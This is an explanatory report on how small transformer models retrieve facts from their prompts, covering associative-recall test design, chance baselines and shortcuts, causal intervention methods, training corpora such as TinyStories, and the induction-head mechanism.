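# How Small Language Models Retrieve Facts from Their Context

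## What it means to retrieve a fact from the context

In-context retrieval is a language model's ability to answer using information in its prompt. A language model is a neural network that receives a text, called the prompt or context, and predicts how it continues. Suppose a prompt opens with "The secret code is maple", continues with a few unrelated sentences, and ends with "What is the secret code?" If the model answers "maple", it has retrieved the fact from the context. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) studies small models using prompts of this form. The code words come from a fixed list of 512, so a blind guess would be right about once in 500 tries.

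The *key* in such a prompt is the item that names the fact (here "the secret code"), the *value* is the item to return ("maple"), and the *query* is the later repetition of the key that prompts the model to return the value. In a prompt about where several people live, the names are the keys and the cities are the values. Xu labels the position of the code word KEY, but in these terms it is the position of the value.

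A model can also answer questions whose answers appear nowhere in the prompt. Given "The capital of Hungary is", a model is likely to continue with "Budapest", because training has stored that fact in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) calls this parametric memory.

When the context and a model's memory both supply an answer, it is hard to separate their effects. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told 31 models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Larger models relied more on memory, but the wording of the question alone could change how often a model gave the memorised answer by as much as 95 percentage points. Shih and colleagues kept a false claim fixed and varied only its stated authority. The model Qwen2.5-7B followed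 the context on 90% of prompts with wording such as "The grass is definitely purple", but on only 14% when the same kind of claim was presented as an unverified rumour. A model that answers "Warsaw" may therefore have failed to find "London", or may have found it and given it less weight.

An answer that agrees with the context is ambiguous too, because the model may have no memorised answer to override. The smaller models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested almost never gave a book's memorised author when the prompt named a false one. But most of these models had not memorised the authors. When the prompt named no false author, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters (weights) got 0% of the authors right. An invented code word avoids this problem because the weights hold no competing answer.

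### How a transformer arrives at an answer

The models in this report are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. To write a longer answer, it adds the predicted token to the text and predicts again.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that later work on circuits largely follows. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers in a small model. That vector starts the *residual stream* at the token's position. The vectors then pass through a series of *layers*, each of which contains several attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block that works on every position separately. Heads and MLPs read from the stream and add their output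 to it, so at any point the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have written. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. In the example, the model answers correctly if "maple" has the highest logit after the closing question mark.

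Only attention heads move information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but its prediction depends only on the current token. In the secret code example, a model cannot predict "maple" from the question mark alone, so at least one head has to bring the code word forward from earlier in the prompt. Researchers want to know which heads do this, in which layers, and in how many steps.

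Where a head looks is separable from what it copies. To settle where it looks, the head computes an *attention query* vector at the current position *i* and an *attention key* vector at each position *j* up to and including *i*. The dot product of the two vectors is a score for position *j*, and the softmax turns the scores into weights *A*<sub>ij</sub> that add up to 1. To settle what it copies, the head computes an *attention value* vector at each position, *v*<sub>j</sub> = *W*<sub>V</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>, where *x*<sub>j</sub> is the residual stream there and *W*<sub>V</sub> is a matrix of weights. The head then adds the following to the stream at position *i*:

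*W*<sub>O</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>ij</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>

This is a weighted average of the attention values, passed through a second matrix, *W*<sub>O</sub>. Suppose that a head at the question mark puts a weight of 0.9 on "maple". Its output then consists almost entirely of whatever *W*<sub>V</sub> and *W*<sub>O</sub> extract from that position. That could be the identity of the word, but it could also be only the fact that the word is a noun. (Attention keys, values and queries are vectors inside the head, and the prefix "attention" keeps them apart from the key, value and query of the prompt.)

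The weights start random, and training adjusts them step by step so that the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. A *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model at one moment of training. For example, in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) trained one design with 51 million parameters from two seeds for 10,000 steps each and used 51 checkpoints per run, 200 steps apart.

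### What would show that certain heads retrieve the fact

A *circuit* is a small set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse part of a graph that is causally responsible for a behaviour. The graph's nodes are the model's components, and an edge joins two of them if the output of one can reach the other through the residual stream. The best-known example is induction, a two-head circuit for continuing repeated patterns, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines at length.

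Suppose someone claims that four particular heads retrieve the secret code. The easiest evidence to collect is their attention weights. If the four heads attend strongly to "maple" from the question mark, that is a good reason to examine them further but only weak support for the claim, since a head can attend to a position and pass on nothing that affects the answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a 2019 demonstration by Serrano and Smith that attention patterns are an unreliable guide to causal importance. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue more generally in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that observations of a model's activations (the numbers its components output on a given prompt) support only claims about association. To claim that a component affects the answer, researchers have to change the component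 and check whether the answer changes. Even then, the result covers only the changes and prompts they tried, and other components may matter as well.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, give exact definitions for two such interventions. Let *a* be the prompt with "maple" and *a*′ the same prompt with "river". Let *Y* be the logit of "maple" minus the logit of "river", and let *M* stand for the activations of the four heads. Then:

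necessity = *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′))

sufficiency = *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*)) − *Y*(*a*′, *M*(*a*′))

Necessity is how much the model's preference for "maple" falls when the prompt has "maple" but the activations of the four heads alone are replaced with those from the "river" prompt. Sufficiency is how much that preference rises when the prompt has "river" but the activations of the four heads alone are replaced with those from the "maple" prompt. Ablation, which replaces the heads' output with zero or an average, is a cruder test of necessity.

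A head with a low necessity score may still contribute to the answer, because later components can compensate when it fails. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored heads in GPT-2 small on a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names that appeared earlier. Previous research had identified a group of main heads that supply the name and a group of backups that take over when the main heads fail. Under ordinary scoring, the main heads scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74. When the researchers held later components at their normal activations to prevent them from compensating, the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

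A head may score high because it matters to everything the model does. Researchers usually guard against this by ablating an equal number of randomly chosen components for comparison. Li and Subramani extracted circuits from five models, and for most tasks, ablating the circuit did more damage than ablating the random set. But the circuits were still not specific to their tasks. When the units were whole heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits did. With a second method of finding circuits, the difference was 5.4 points. So one would also want evidence that the model can do other things without the four heads.

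Even showing that a head is needed does not show what it does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found heads in a 7-billion-parameter model whose removal damaged its arithmetic with clock times. For the leading head, restoring its activations within the same prompt repaired 82% of the damage. But the head was carrying something general about the prompt, not the instruction to add or subtract. Moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, while an activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. A head that is necessary for the secret code could likewise carry the information that a code word should come next, while other heads supply the word.

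A circuit can also be sufficient but incomplete. When several heads do the same job, a few of them may reproduce the behaviour while the rest go unnoticed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) raises this problem, drawing on earlier work. It also cites evidence that small changes in the ablation method can change a circuit's scores considerably. The claim about the four heads is therefore strongest when it holds under several kinds of intervention, and it should not rest on one ablation result.

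### Two meanings of "probe"

Researchers use "probe" for two things. The LAMA probe, from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), is a set of test prompts that present facts as fill-in-the-blank sentences to measure what a model has stored in its weights. Xu's "key-retrieval probe" is the secret-code prompt, and Xu also uses "probe" for training sequences of that form.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a method in which researchers train a classifier to predict some property from a model's internal representations. For example, a classifier might use the residual stream after the third layer to predict which code word the prompt contained.

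The names *retrieval test* and *linear probe* distinguish two methods that are easily confused. A retrieval test is a set of prompts whose correct answers the model must look up in the context, and it measures what the model answers. A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see whether it can predict a given variable from them. It need not involve the model's answer. The two methods can give different results. Shih and colleagues could read the stated authority of a claim almost perfectly from every layer of a model, yet changing that information at any single layer had little effect on whether the model followed the claim.

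### Why researchers use small models and simple stories

Large models also retrieve facts from their context, and some researchers study them directly, but in a small model researchers can inspect everything. Elhage and colleagues studied only transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and could follow much of the computation in the weights. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence that induction explains most of what models gain from context. They rated it strong and causal for small models without MLPs, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and only correlational for large models.

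Small models also take so little compute that researchers can train them many times, which matters because a single run may not be typical. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes three transformers, each with twelve layers and one head per layer, that learned the same retrieval problem. The first useful head in all three linked the two tokens of each pair in the input. After that the circuits were very different, and each used four heads where three would have been enough. A researcher who had trained only one of these models could not have known which parts of its circuit were typical.

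Researchers who train a model themselves also have the advantage of knowing its training data. With a model trained on much of the web, it is difficult to rule out that the training text included something close to a test sentence. Large models may not use the same circuits as small ones, so the findings have to be checked on large models.

Some studies train models on artificial sequences of symbols. Those that use text closer to natural language usually train them on the *TinyStories* corpus (Eldan and Li, 2023), a set of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in words a three- or four-year-old would understand. Without more specific prompts, the two models kept writing similar stories, so each prompt named a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from about 1,500 basic words, and often a feature such as dialogue or a bad ending. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters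 learned to write fluent stories from this corpus, typically in less than a day on one GPU. Their attention heads also showed clearer patterns than those of larger models.

One of the project's examples tests retrieval. Alice and Jack meet a girl who says that she is Jane and asks for their names. A four-layer model from the project had Alice introduce herself and Jack correctly. A one-layer model had Jack say "I'm Jane", and a model with 2.5 million parameters invented a character named Daisy. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on ordinary web text, answered "Jack and Kate". A single prompt is weak evidence, but it shows that models of this size can sometimes pick the right names out of a story.

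The corpus suits the study of retrieval because it contains little factual knowledge that could compete with the prompt. Its simplicity is also a drawback. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) uses TinyStories for quick training but warns that highly intricate circuits are unlikely to form on it. The stories are also formulaic, so a model can make some predictions without using the context. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, counted "once upon a time" in 59% of them. When they examined the weights of a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, the strongest link they found between two tokens ran from the start of a story to "once".

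Their replacement, SimpleStories, has about 2 million stories each in English and Japanese. The instructions for each story fixed the first letter and part of speech of its opening word, so the most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7.5% of the English stories. Each story also has labels for its topic, theme, style and narrative feature, which linear probes can be trained to predict. The labels are noisy. When a language model read the stories and guessed the labels, it matched the topic 49% of the time and the other three between 15% and 23% of the time. Finke and colleagues trained models of 1.25 to 35 million parameters on the corpus, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

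A model trained on children's stories seldom needs to recall a fact from several sentences earlier. For the code-word experiments, Xu therefore replaced about one in ten TinyStories training sequences with a code-word sequence, so these models directly practiced the lookup that the retrieval test measures.

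## How retrieval tests are built and which shortcuts they must rule out

A retrieval test measures lookup only if a model must match the query to a key to score well. Several designs are in use, including the code-word prompt, and they differ a good deal in how well a model can score without matching.

### The main designs

The oldest design is *associative recall*, in which the prompt lists pairs of symbols and then repeats one of the keys. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, give this example:

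A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

The letters are the keys, the digits are the values, and the final C is the query. Arora and colleagues trace the task to 2014 work on recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary instead of using attention. Their own prompts have 32 pairs from a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values, with a divider token before the single query. They trained small models on about 100,000 such prompts and counted only errors on the answer, so the models never had to predict the random pairs.

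In the *multi-query* form, several queries follow the same list. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, credit it to *Zoology*, a 2023 paper by Simran Arora (a different Arora) and colleagues. The vocabulary grew from about 50 tokens to about 8,000, and a model now had to answer for several keys in one prompt. After A 6 I 9 C 7 P 1 S 4 D 2, for instance, the queries C, A and D should produce 7, 6 and 2. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, uses a version that queries every key once:

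(*a*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub>, *b*<sub>n</sub>, divider, *a*<sub>π(1)</sub>, …, *a*<sub>π(n)</sub>)

The keys *a* are *n* different tokens from a set of 4,096. The values *b* come from a separate set of the same size. The random reordering π puts the queries in a different order from the pairs.

In all these lists, the value comes directly after its key, which seldom happens in real sentences. Arora and colleagues therefore also built *Associative Treecall*, which generates each document from a random grammar so that a key and its value can have other tokens between them.

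For models small enough to take apart completely, two or three pairs are enough. *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers* describes two tests of this kind for two-layer models. One has eight made-up keys and eight made-up values:

K3 V4 ; K1 V7 ; K5 V0 ; Q K5 →

Here Q announces the query, and the correct answer is V0. The other test has the same layout but uses sixteen names and sixteen ordinary words:

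Mara amber ; Ivo cedar ; Sera linen ; Q Ivo →

The answer is "cedar". Despite the words, this is still a list and not a text.

The code-word prompt puts the fact into something closer to a story, with filler between the fact and the question. A test can also state several facts in plain sentences, which suits models trained on ordinary web text. For example:

Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in

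The correct continuation is "Paris". A model that copies whatever followed an earlier "in" will produce one of the two cities, but it needs the name to determine which one is correct.

### Tests inside training and tests after it

With the lists, the test is also the training data. The models see nothing else, and the researchers hold back some prompts for evaluation. Xu instead mixed code-word sequences into ordinary training on stories and gave them a loss (the error that training reduces) of their own:

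*L* = *L*<sub>text</sub> + λ *L*<sub>test</sub>

The weight λ was 2 until step 4,000 and 4 from then on, so the lookup probably affected these models more than one would expect from its one-in-ten share of the sequences.

Other tests are used only after training. For models trained on web text, Xu built 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with the form "filler, A, B, filler, A", where A and B are random tokens from about 9,900 candidates. The correct continuation is B. Ordinary text contains almost nothing like this, so a model that succeeds has generalised from other material. Three models with about a billion active parameters each got between 1.0% and 4.8% right. Guessing among all the candidates would score 0.01%, but copying a random earlier token would score about 0.4% if the filler tokens are all different, so the lowest result (20 correct answers out of 2,000) is less impressive than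 a comparison with guessing suggests. Xu judged the 51-million-parameter model too small for these sequences to show anything, and used the code-word test there instead.

Researchers can also look for retrieval in natural text. Xu selected places in web pages where the correct next token had already appeared earlier on the page. Brösamle used pairs of tokens that are rare in the training data, mostly parts of names and technical terms, to limit how much a model's weights could help. He measured how well the model predicted the second token when the pair recurred, then replaced the earlier occurrences with random tokens and measured again. The difference is what the model gained from the context.

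If a model passes a test that was part of its training, such training can produce the lookup, but the circuit behind it may exist only because the researchers trained for it. Passing an unfamiliar test is evidence that training on ordinary text was enough to produce the lookup.

### What a model can score without matching

Suppose a prompt has *K* pairs with *K* different values, and the query is equally likely to name any pair. A model that ignores the query and picks one of the values is right with probability 1/*K*. Using the positions of the pairs or the frequency of words does not help, because neither carries information about which pair the query names. The score to beat is therefore 1/2 with two people and two cities, 1/3 with three pairs, and 1/32 with 32 pairs.

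Chance accuracy should be calculated from the values in the prompt rather than the whole vocabulary. In Brösamle's test, a model that copies a random value from a prompt with eight pairs scores 12.5% without matching anything. That is about 500 times the 0.02% it would score by guessing among all 4,096 values.

Repeated values raise the floor further. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, draw the values for up to 32 pairs from only 26 tokens, so some values occur several times in one prompt. A model that returns the value of a randomly chosen pair picks the right pair 1 time in 32. When it picks a wrong one, the value still happens to be correct 1 time in 26:

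1/32 + (31/32 × 1/26) ≈ 0.068

A model could score above 6.8% without linking keys to values by returning the most frequent value in the list, although Boesch and Wee call 6.8% the best such a model can do. In 32 draws from 26 tokens, the most frequent one usually comes up three to five times, which gives an expected score of about 12%. Most of their results are so far above both scores that the difference does not matter. But one recurrent model, tested without one of its usual components, scored 15%, which is more than twice 6.8% but so close to 12% that the model may have learned little more than to return the most frequent value.

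| Test | Guess from all possible values | Best simple strategy without matching |
|---|---|---|
| Two people in two cities | depends on the list of cities | either city: 50% |
| Word pairs, three in the prompt | 6.3% | any value in the prompt: 33% |
| Word pairs, four in the prompt | 6.3% | any value in the prompt: 25% |
| Brösamle's lists with 32 pairs | 0.02% | any value in the prompt: about 3% |
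| Boesch and Wee's lists with 32 pairs | 3.8% | the most frequent value: about 12% |
| One code word from a list of 512 | 0.2% | the only code word: 100% |

Differences in the floor also complicate comparisons between tests. Suppose that a model matches correctly on a fraction *p* of prompts and picks a random value from the prompt on the rest. Its accuracy is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)/*K*

*Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers* analyses a model on made-up symbols. The model answered 95.6% of three-pair prompts and 72.8% of four-pair prompts correctly. If the values in each prompt are all different and the model guesses among them whenever it fails to retrieve the answer, its retrieval rate *p* is 93% for three pairs and 64% for four. The drop in *p* is larger than the drop in accuracy because correct guesses add more to the four-pair score.

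### Closing off the shortcuts

The 1/*K* floor holds only if every position in the list is equally likely to hold the answer. If 80% of the questions were about the first person mentioned, a model could score 80% by always copying the first city. The word-pair test in *Retrieval Motif Emergence in Small Transformers* prevents this by querying each slot equally often and shuffling the order of the pairs. It also never repeats a key or a value within a prompt. A repeated key would leave the correct answer undefined unless the researchers added a rule. When Brösamle paired one key with several values, ordinary transformers spread their predictions over those values, while his variant of attention picked the most recent one.

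Test designers disagree on whether keys and values should come from separate vocabularies. Arora and colleagues keep them apart, as does Brösamle. No token can then be a value in one pair and a key in the next, so the correct answer is unambiguous. But a model can learn which tokens are values and guess only among those. Okpekpe and Orvieto emphasise letting any token play either role, so a model has to work out the roles from the prompt. The lists still alternate strictly between keys and values, however, and a model that has learned this pattern can again guess among the values alone. Mixing the vocabularies makes the shortcut harder to learn but does not lower the accuracy a model can reach by guessing.

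The *gap* is the distance between the fact and the question. If the gap were always the same, an attention head could find the answer by looking back a fixed number of positions, whatever the words were. In Xu's code-word test, the gap varies from 5 to 30. If all 26 gaps are equally common, a head that always looks back the same distance finds the code word less than 4% of the time.

The material between the pairs and the query also matters. Boesch and Wee placed four pairs at the start of a sequence, followed by a long stretch of distractors made of the same kinds of token, with the query at the end. Recurrent models that could handle 32 pairs in a plain list fell to chance on these four. In a harder version, the distractors include decoy pairs that reuse the original keys with new values, and the first value given for a key is the correct one. A model can no longer succeed by storing any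 pair whose key looks familiar. It can still exploit position by returning one of the first four values at random, which scores about 26%.

Another danger is that a model has simply memorised the test prompts. How serious this is depends on how many different prompts exist. With sixteen names and sixteen words, and no repeats within a prompt, there are

(16 × 15) × (16 × 15) × 2 = 115,200

possible two-pair prompts. The word-pair training set contains 30,000 of them, so a new two-pair prompt drawn at random would have about a one in four chance of being in it already. For three pairs the same calculation gives nearly 34 million prompts, and the chance drops below 0.1%. The word-pair test avoids the problem by removing duplicates between the training and test sets.

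The same work includes a model trained on a single story of 1,168 tokens, so little text that the model could do little but memorise it. Accuracy on the training portion rose to 100%, while accuracy on held-out passages fell from 7.7% after the first pass through the data to 2.6% (3 correct answers out of 117) at the end. The model would have scored perfectly on a retrieval test without held-out prompts.

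Held-out prompts that resemble the training prompts do not show how far the lookup extends, so researchers also use *out-of-distribution* sets, which differ from the training prompts in some chosen way. The symbol and word-pair tests use four pairs instead of three. Xu's set has longer gaps and added distractors. Late in training, one model answered 84% of the ordinary prompts correctly but only 22% of the prompts in Xu's set. Because the gap and the distractors change together, the score alone cannot show which change lowered it.

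A more direct check is to change the pairs and see whether the model's answer changes with them. Boesch and Wee reassign the values in a trained model's prompt so that every key has a new one, but still score the old value as correct. The score should collapse if the model matches keys, because it will now give the new value, but stay the same if the model merely favours a conspicuous value in the list. Arora and colleagues change only the key. In their transformers that had solved the task, replacing the queried key in the list with another token cut the probability of the correct answer from almost 100% to about 5 or 6%. Guessing among 32 values would give about 3%, so these models clearly relied on the key.

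### A prompt with one code word does not require a key

Every prompt in the code-word test uses the same key, "the secret code", and the same question, and each contains only one code word. A model can therefore pass by learning which 512 tokens are code words and copying whichever one appears in the prompt. It does not have to connect a code word such as "maple" with the words "The secret code is", or compare those words with the question. Training would not reward it for doing so, because no prompt contains a second code word with a different key. This is an inference from the form of the prompts, not one of Xu's findings.

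The test still measures in-context retrieval in the broad sense, because the model has to find the code word and carry it forward. But finding the only word of a certain type is easier than finding the word that belongs to a given key, and it may need a simpler circuit. A model could also have learned to match the key, but accuracy on these prompts does not show which method it uses.

One of Xu's results fits the simpler account. In one of six training runs, the four heads that the answer depends on are all in the first layer. At the position of "maple", a first-layer head can detect the word itself and perhaps where it is in the text, but not that "The secret code is" came just before, because no earlier head has copied that information to that position. The head can therefore recognise a code word without being able to determine what it is a code for.

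The argument depends on what the prompts contain, and Xu's two 2026 papers describe them differently. In the February paper, a sequence contains a "codeword-value pair" and the model has to predict the value when given the code word, so the code word is the key. In the May paper, Xu gives the wording about the secret code, where the code word is the answer. Both descriptions mention only one pair per sequence, so the shortcut seems to be available either way. It would be less reliable if words from the list of 512 also appeared in the filler, since the model would then have to choose among them. The out-of-distribution set would also rule it out if its distractors are other code words, but Xu does not specify what they are. The prompt generator in Xu's published code would settle both points.

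Tests for much larger models share this weakness. Brösamle uses the easiest task from RULER, a set of long-context tests. The task hides a seven-digit number in repeated text and asks for it at the end, so a model only needs to find the one number. He points out that this requires very little memory in principle, unlike remembering a list of many pairs.

A test can rule out this shortcut by including a second fact of the same type. Suppose a prompt says "The red code is maple" and "The blue code is river", and then asks for one of the two codes. If the question is about each colour equally often, and neither code tends to come first, a model that copies any code word scores 50%, and it must use the key to score well above that. A researcher with an already trained model could try an easier check, similar to Arora and colleagues' experiment, by changing "The secret code is maple" to "The garden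 gate is maple" and keeping the question the same. If the model still answered "maple" with the same confidence, it would not be using the key.

### Why a failed test is ambiguous too

A model can fail a well-built test for two reasons. Its architecture may be unable to represent the lookup with any weights, or suitable weights may exist that training did not find. A failure alone does not show which reason applies, but if any model of the same design and size passes, that rules out the first.

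Recurrent models are the best-documented case of training problems that can look like an inability to retrieve. Earlier work had concluded that they could solve multi-query recall only if their internal state was about as wide as the sequence was long, since a state of fixed size can hold only so much. Okpekpe and Orvieto repeated the comparison in more than 3,000 training runs, with a much finer choice of *learning rates* (how far each training step moves the weights). Transformers did well over a wide range of rates. Mamba and Hyena, two recurrent designs, scored close to zero at most rates and almost perfectly in a narrow band, which the earlier work's coarser grid could miss. With a suitable rate, Mamba solved the task for sequences much longer than its state is wide, so its earlier failures were largely due to training.

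Researchers should tune a model before claiming it can't do the task, but a poorly chosen learning rate does not explain every poor result. Boesch and Wee ran the same check on two recurrent models from which they had removed the *convolution*, a component that blends each token with the few before it. With a better learning rate, one model went from 52% to 87% on lists of 32 pairs, but the other never got above about 17%.

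In Brösamle's experiments, two-layer transformers with one head per layer did not find a solution when he trained them directly on larger numbers of pairs. He had to train the same architecture with a *curriculum*, which starts with short lists of pairs and lengthens them in stages, with each stage continuing from the previous stage's best checkpoint. A researcher who had tried only direct training might have wrongly concluded that a transformer this small cannot store so many pairs.

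Boesch and Wee found an even sharper contrast in the test with four pairs and a long stretch of distractors. One recurrent model scored 2.1%. Copying any of the four values would have scored about 26%, so the model had not even learned to find the list. When they trained the same model with the query close to the list at first and further away later, it reached 100%.

Luck also matters, because individual runs in this experiment tended either to solve the task or to learn almost nothing. Without the distance curriculum, 1 run in 10 succeeded (these runs had extra training queries, which made little difference), compared with 7 in 10 with it. At a success rate of 1 in 10, a researcher who trained three models would see all three fail 73% of the time. The way the curriculum increased the distance could also determine whether runs succeeded. On sequences of 512 tokens, none of six runs succeeded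 when the distance grew on a fixed timetable, but all six did when it grew only while the model's accuracy held up.

A model can also fail a retrieval test even though it can match keys correctly. Brösamle trained models on lists of eight pairs, using a form of attention in which a strong match suppresses the weights on earlier positions. The models handled a few hundred pairs but not thousands, because a small amount of attention leaked to keys that did not match. This leakage is harmless in a short list but adds up in a long one. Setting it to zero, without further training, let the models handle lists of 4,096 pairs almost as well as short ones.

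A failure is stronger evidence that a model is incapable of a task when it persists through every reasonable change to training but disappears with one specific change to the architecture. Okpekpe and Orvieto found such a case in single-layer transformers, which did no better than random guessing on multi-query recall, even when made wider. Adding either a second layer or a convolution solved the problem. A convolution lets each position take in the tokens just before it, so this suggests that the single-layer models lacked a way to record, at each value's position, which key came before it.

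## How attention can look up a value: induction and direct retrieval

An attention head finds tokens by their content or their position, and this makes a list of pairs awkward to search. Take the earlier example again:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C → 3

The final C resembles the C at position 3, but the answer is at position 4. A head that looked for tokens resembling the current one would attend to position 3 and copy "C". *Induction* avoids this by first recording each key at the position of its value, so a later head can find the value by its key.

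### Induction step by step

Let *t*<sub>j</sub> be the token at position *j*, *e*(*t*) the vector for token *t*, and *p*<sub>j</sub> the vector for position *j*. The residual stream starts as *x*<sub>j</sub> = *e*(*t*<sub>j</sub>) + *p*<sub>j</sub>.

In the first layer, a *previous-token head* attends from every position to the one before it. It needs only the position vectors for this, so its attention weights are about the same whatever the tokens are:

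*A*<sub>j,j−1</sub> ≈ 1

The head copies the token it finds there in a changed form, *r*(*t*) = *W*<sub>O1</sub>*W*<sub>V1</sub>*e*(*t*), where the 1 stands for the first layer. Leaving out a copy of the previous position's vector, which plays no further part, the stream is now

*x*′<sub>j</sub> = *e*(*t*<sub>j</sub>) + *p*<sub>j</sub> + *r*(*t*<sub>j−1</sub>)

At position 4 it contains the value 3 and a label, *r*(C), for the key. The label has to differ from *e*(C) so that later layers can distinguish a position that holds C from one that follows C.

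| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 | C |
| Label from the first layer | A | A | 2 | C | 3 | F | 9 | D | 1 |

(At position 1 the head has nothing to attend to except A itself, so the label there is also A. A query for A would match two positions unless the prompt opens with a start marker.)

An *induction head* in the second layer then does the lookup. At position 9 it builds its attention query from the token, *e*(C), and it builds its attention keys from the labels:

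*s*<sub>9j</sub> = (*W*<sub>Q2</sub>*x*′<sub>9</sub>) · (*W*<sub>K2</sub>*x*′<sub>j</sub>)

Training has to shape the two matrices so that *e*(*t*) and *r*(*t*) produce a high score when they come from the same token and a low score otherwise. Position 4 then scores high because its label is C. Position 3 holds C itself, but its label is 2, so it scores low. After the softmax, the head adds this to the stream at position 9:

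*W*<sub>O2</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> *A*<sub>9j</sub>*W*<sub>V2</sub>*x*′<sub>j</sub>

If most of the weight is on position 4, and *W*<sub>V2</sub> picks out the token there and not the label, the output is mostly an encoding of 3. This output raises the logit of 3, so the model gives the right answer.

How much of the weight reaches position 4 depends on the size of the match score. Suppose that position 4 scores *s* and the other *n* − 1 positions score 0. Then

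*A*<sub>94</sub> = e<sup>s</sup> / (e<sup>s</sup> + *n* − 1)

With nine positions and a match score of 5, the matching position gets 148.4 / 156.4, or about 95%, of the attention. With a match score of 2, it gets 7.4 / 15.4, or about 48%, and each of the other positions gets 6.5%. The head still copies 3 more strongly than anything else, but about half of its output now comes from the wrong positions. Longer lists need higher scores. A list of 32 pairs plus a query has 65 positions, so a match score of 5 gives the right one only 70% of the attention, and getting back to 95% takes a score of about 7.1. This leakage limited Brösamle's models on very long lists.

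*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no MLPs, are enough for this circuit. In its construction, the first layer uses only positions and the second uses only content. Trained models can still use MLPs, even though induction does not require them. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces a two-layer induction circuit in which the information for matching and copying runs mainly through the first MLP.

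Ordinary sentences need a longer label. In "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in", both cities follow the word "in", so a previous-token head gives them the same label and the lookup matches both equally. To distinguish them, the first layer has to bring "Anna" to the position of "Paris" from three tokens back. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) call how far back a label reaches its context radius in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are still enough in principle, by extending the proof to induction that matches on any fixed number of preceding tokens.

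There is also direct evidence that the label works through the attention key, as the derivation requires. Cheng and colleagues worked mainly with hybrid models, which combine full attention with recurrent layers or layers that attend only to nearby tokens. They disrupted the information about the preceding token at the value's position, then restored only the attention key there. In the released model Qwen3.5-4B, the disruption lowered the logit difference between the right value and a wrong one by 1.44, and restoring the key recovered 1.42 of that. Recovery in the other models ranged from 83% to about 100%. Restoring the attention value or the attention query instead recovered much less.

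### Where the account came from

Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in two-layer models in 2021. A year later, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour, without reference to the weights. They show the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it again. Researchers can apply this definition to large models, but it does not explain how the head finds the right position.

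Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, proposed an account of what the weight matrices store. If token vectors are random and have many dimensions, any two of them are almost at right angles. With 128 dimensions, the dot product of two different vectors is typically around 0.09, compared with about 1 for a vector with itself. A matrix can then store a list of pairs as a sum of products, and multiplying it by one member of a pair returns the other member plus a little noise. Induction takes three such matrices:

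*W*<sub>K1</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j</sub> *p*<sub>j−1</sub><sup>T</sup>

*W*<sub>K2</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> *e*(*t*) *r*(*t*)<sup>T</sup>

*W*<sub>O2</sub> = Σ<sub>t</sub> *u*(*t*) (*W*<sub>V2</sub>*e*(*t*))<sup>T</sup>

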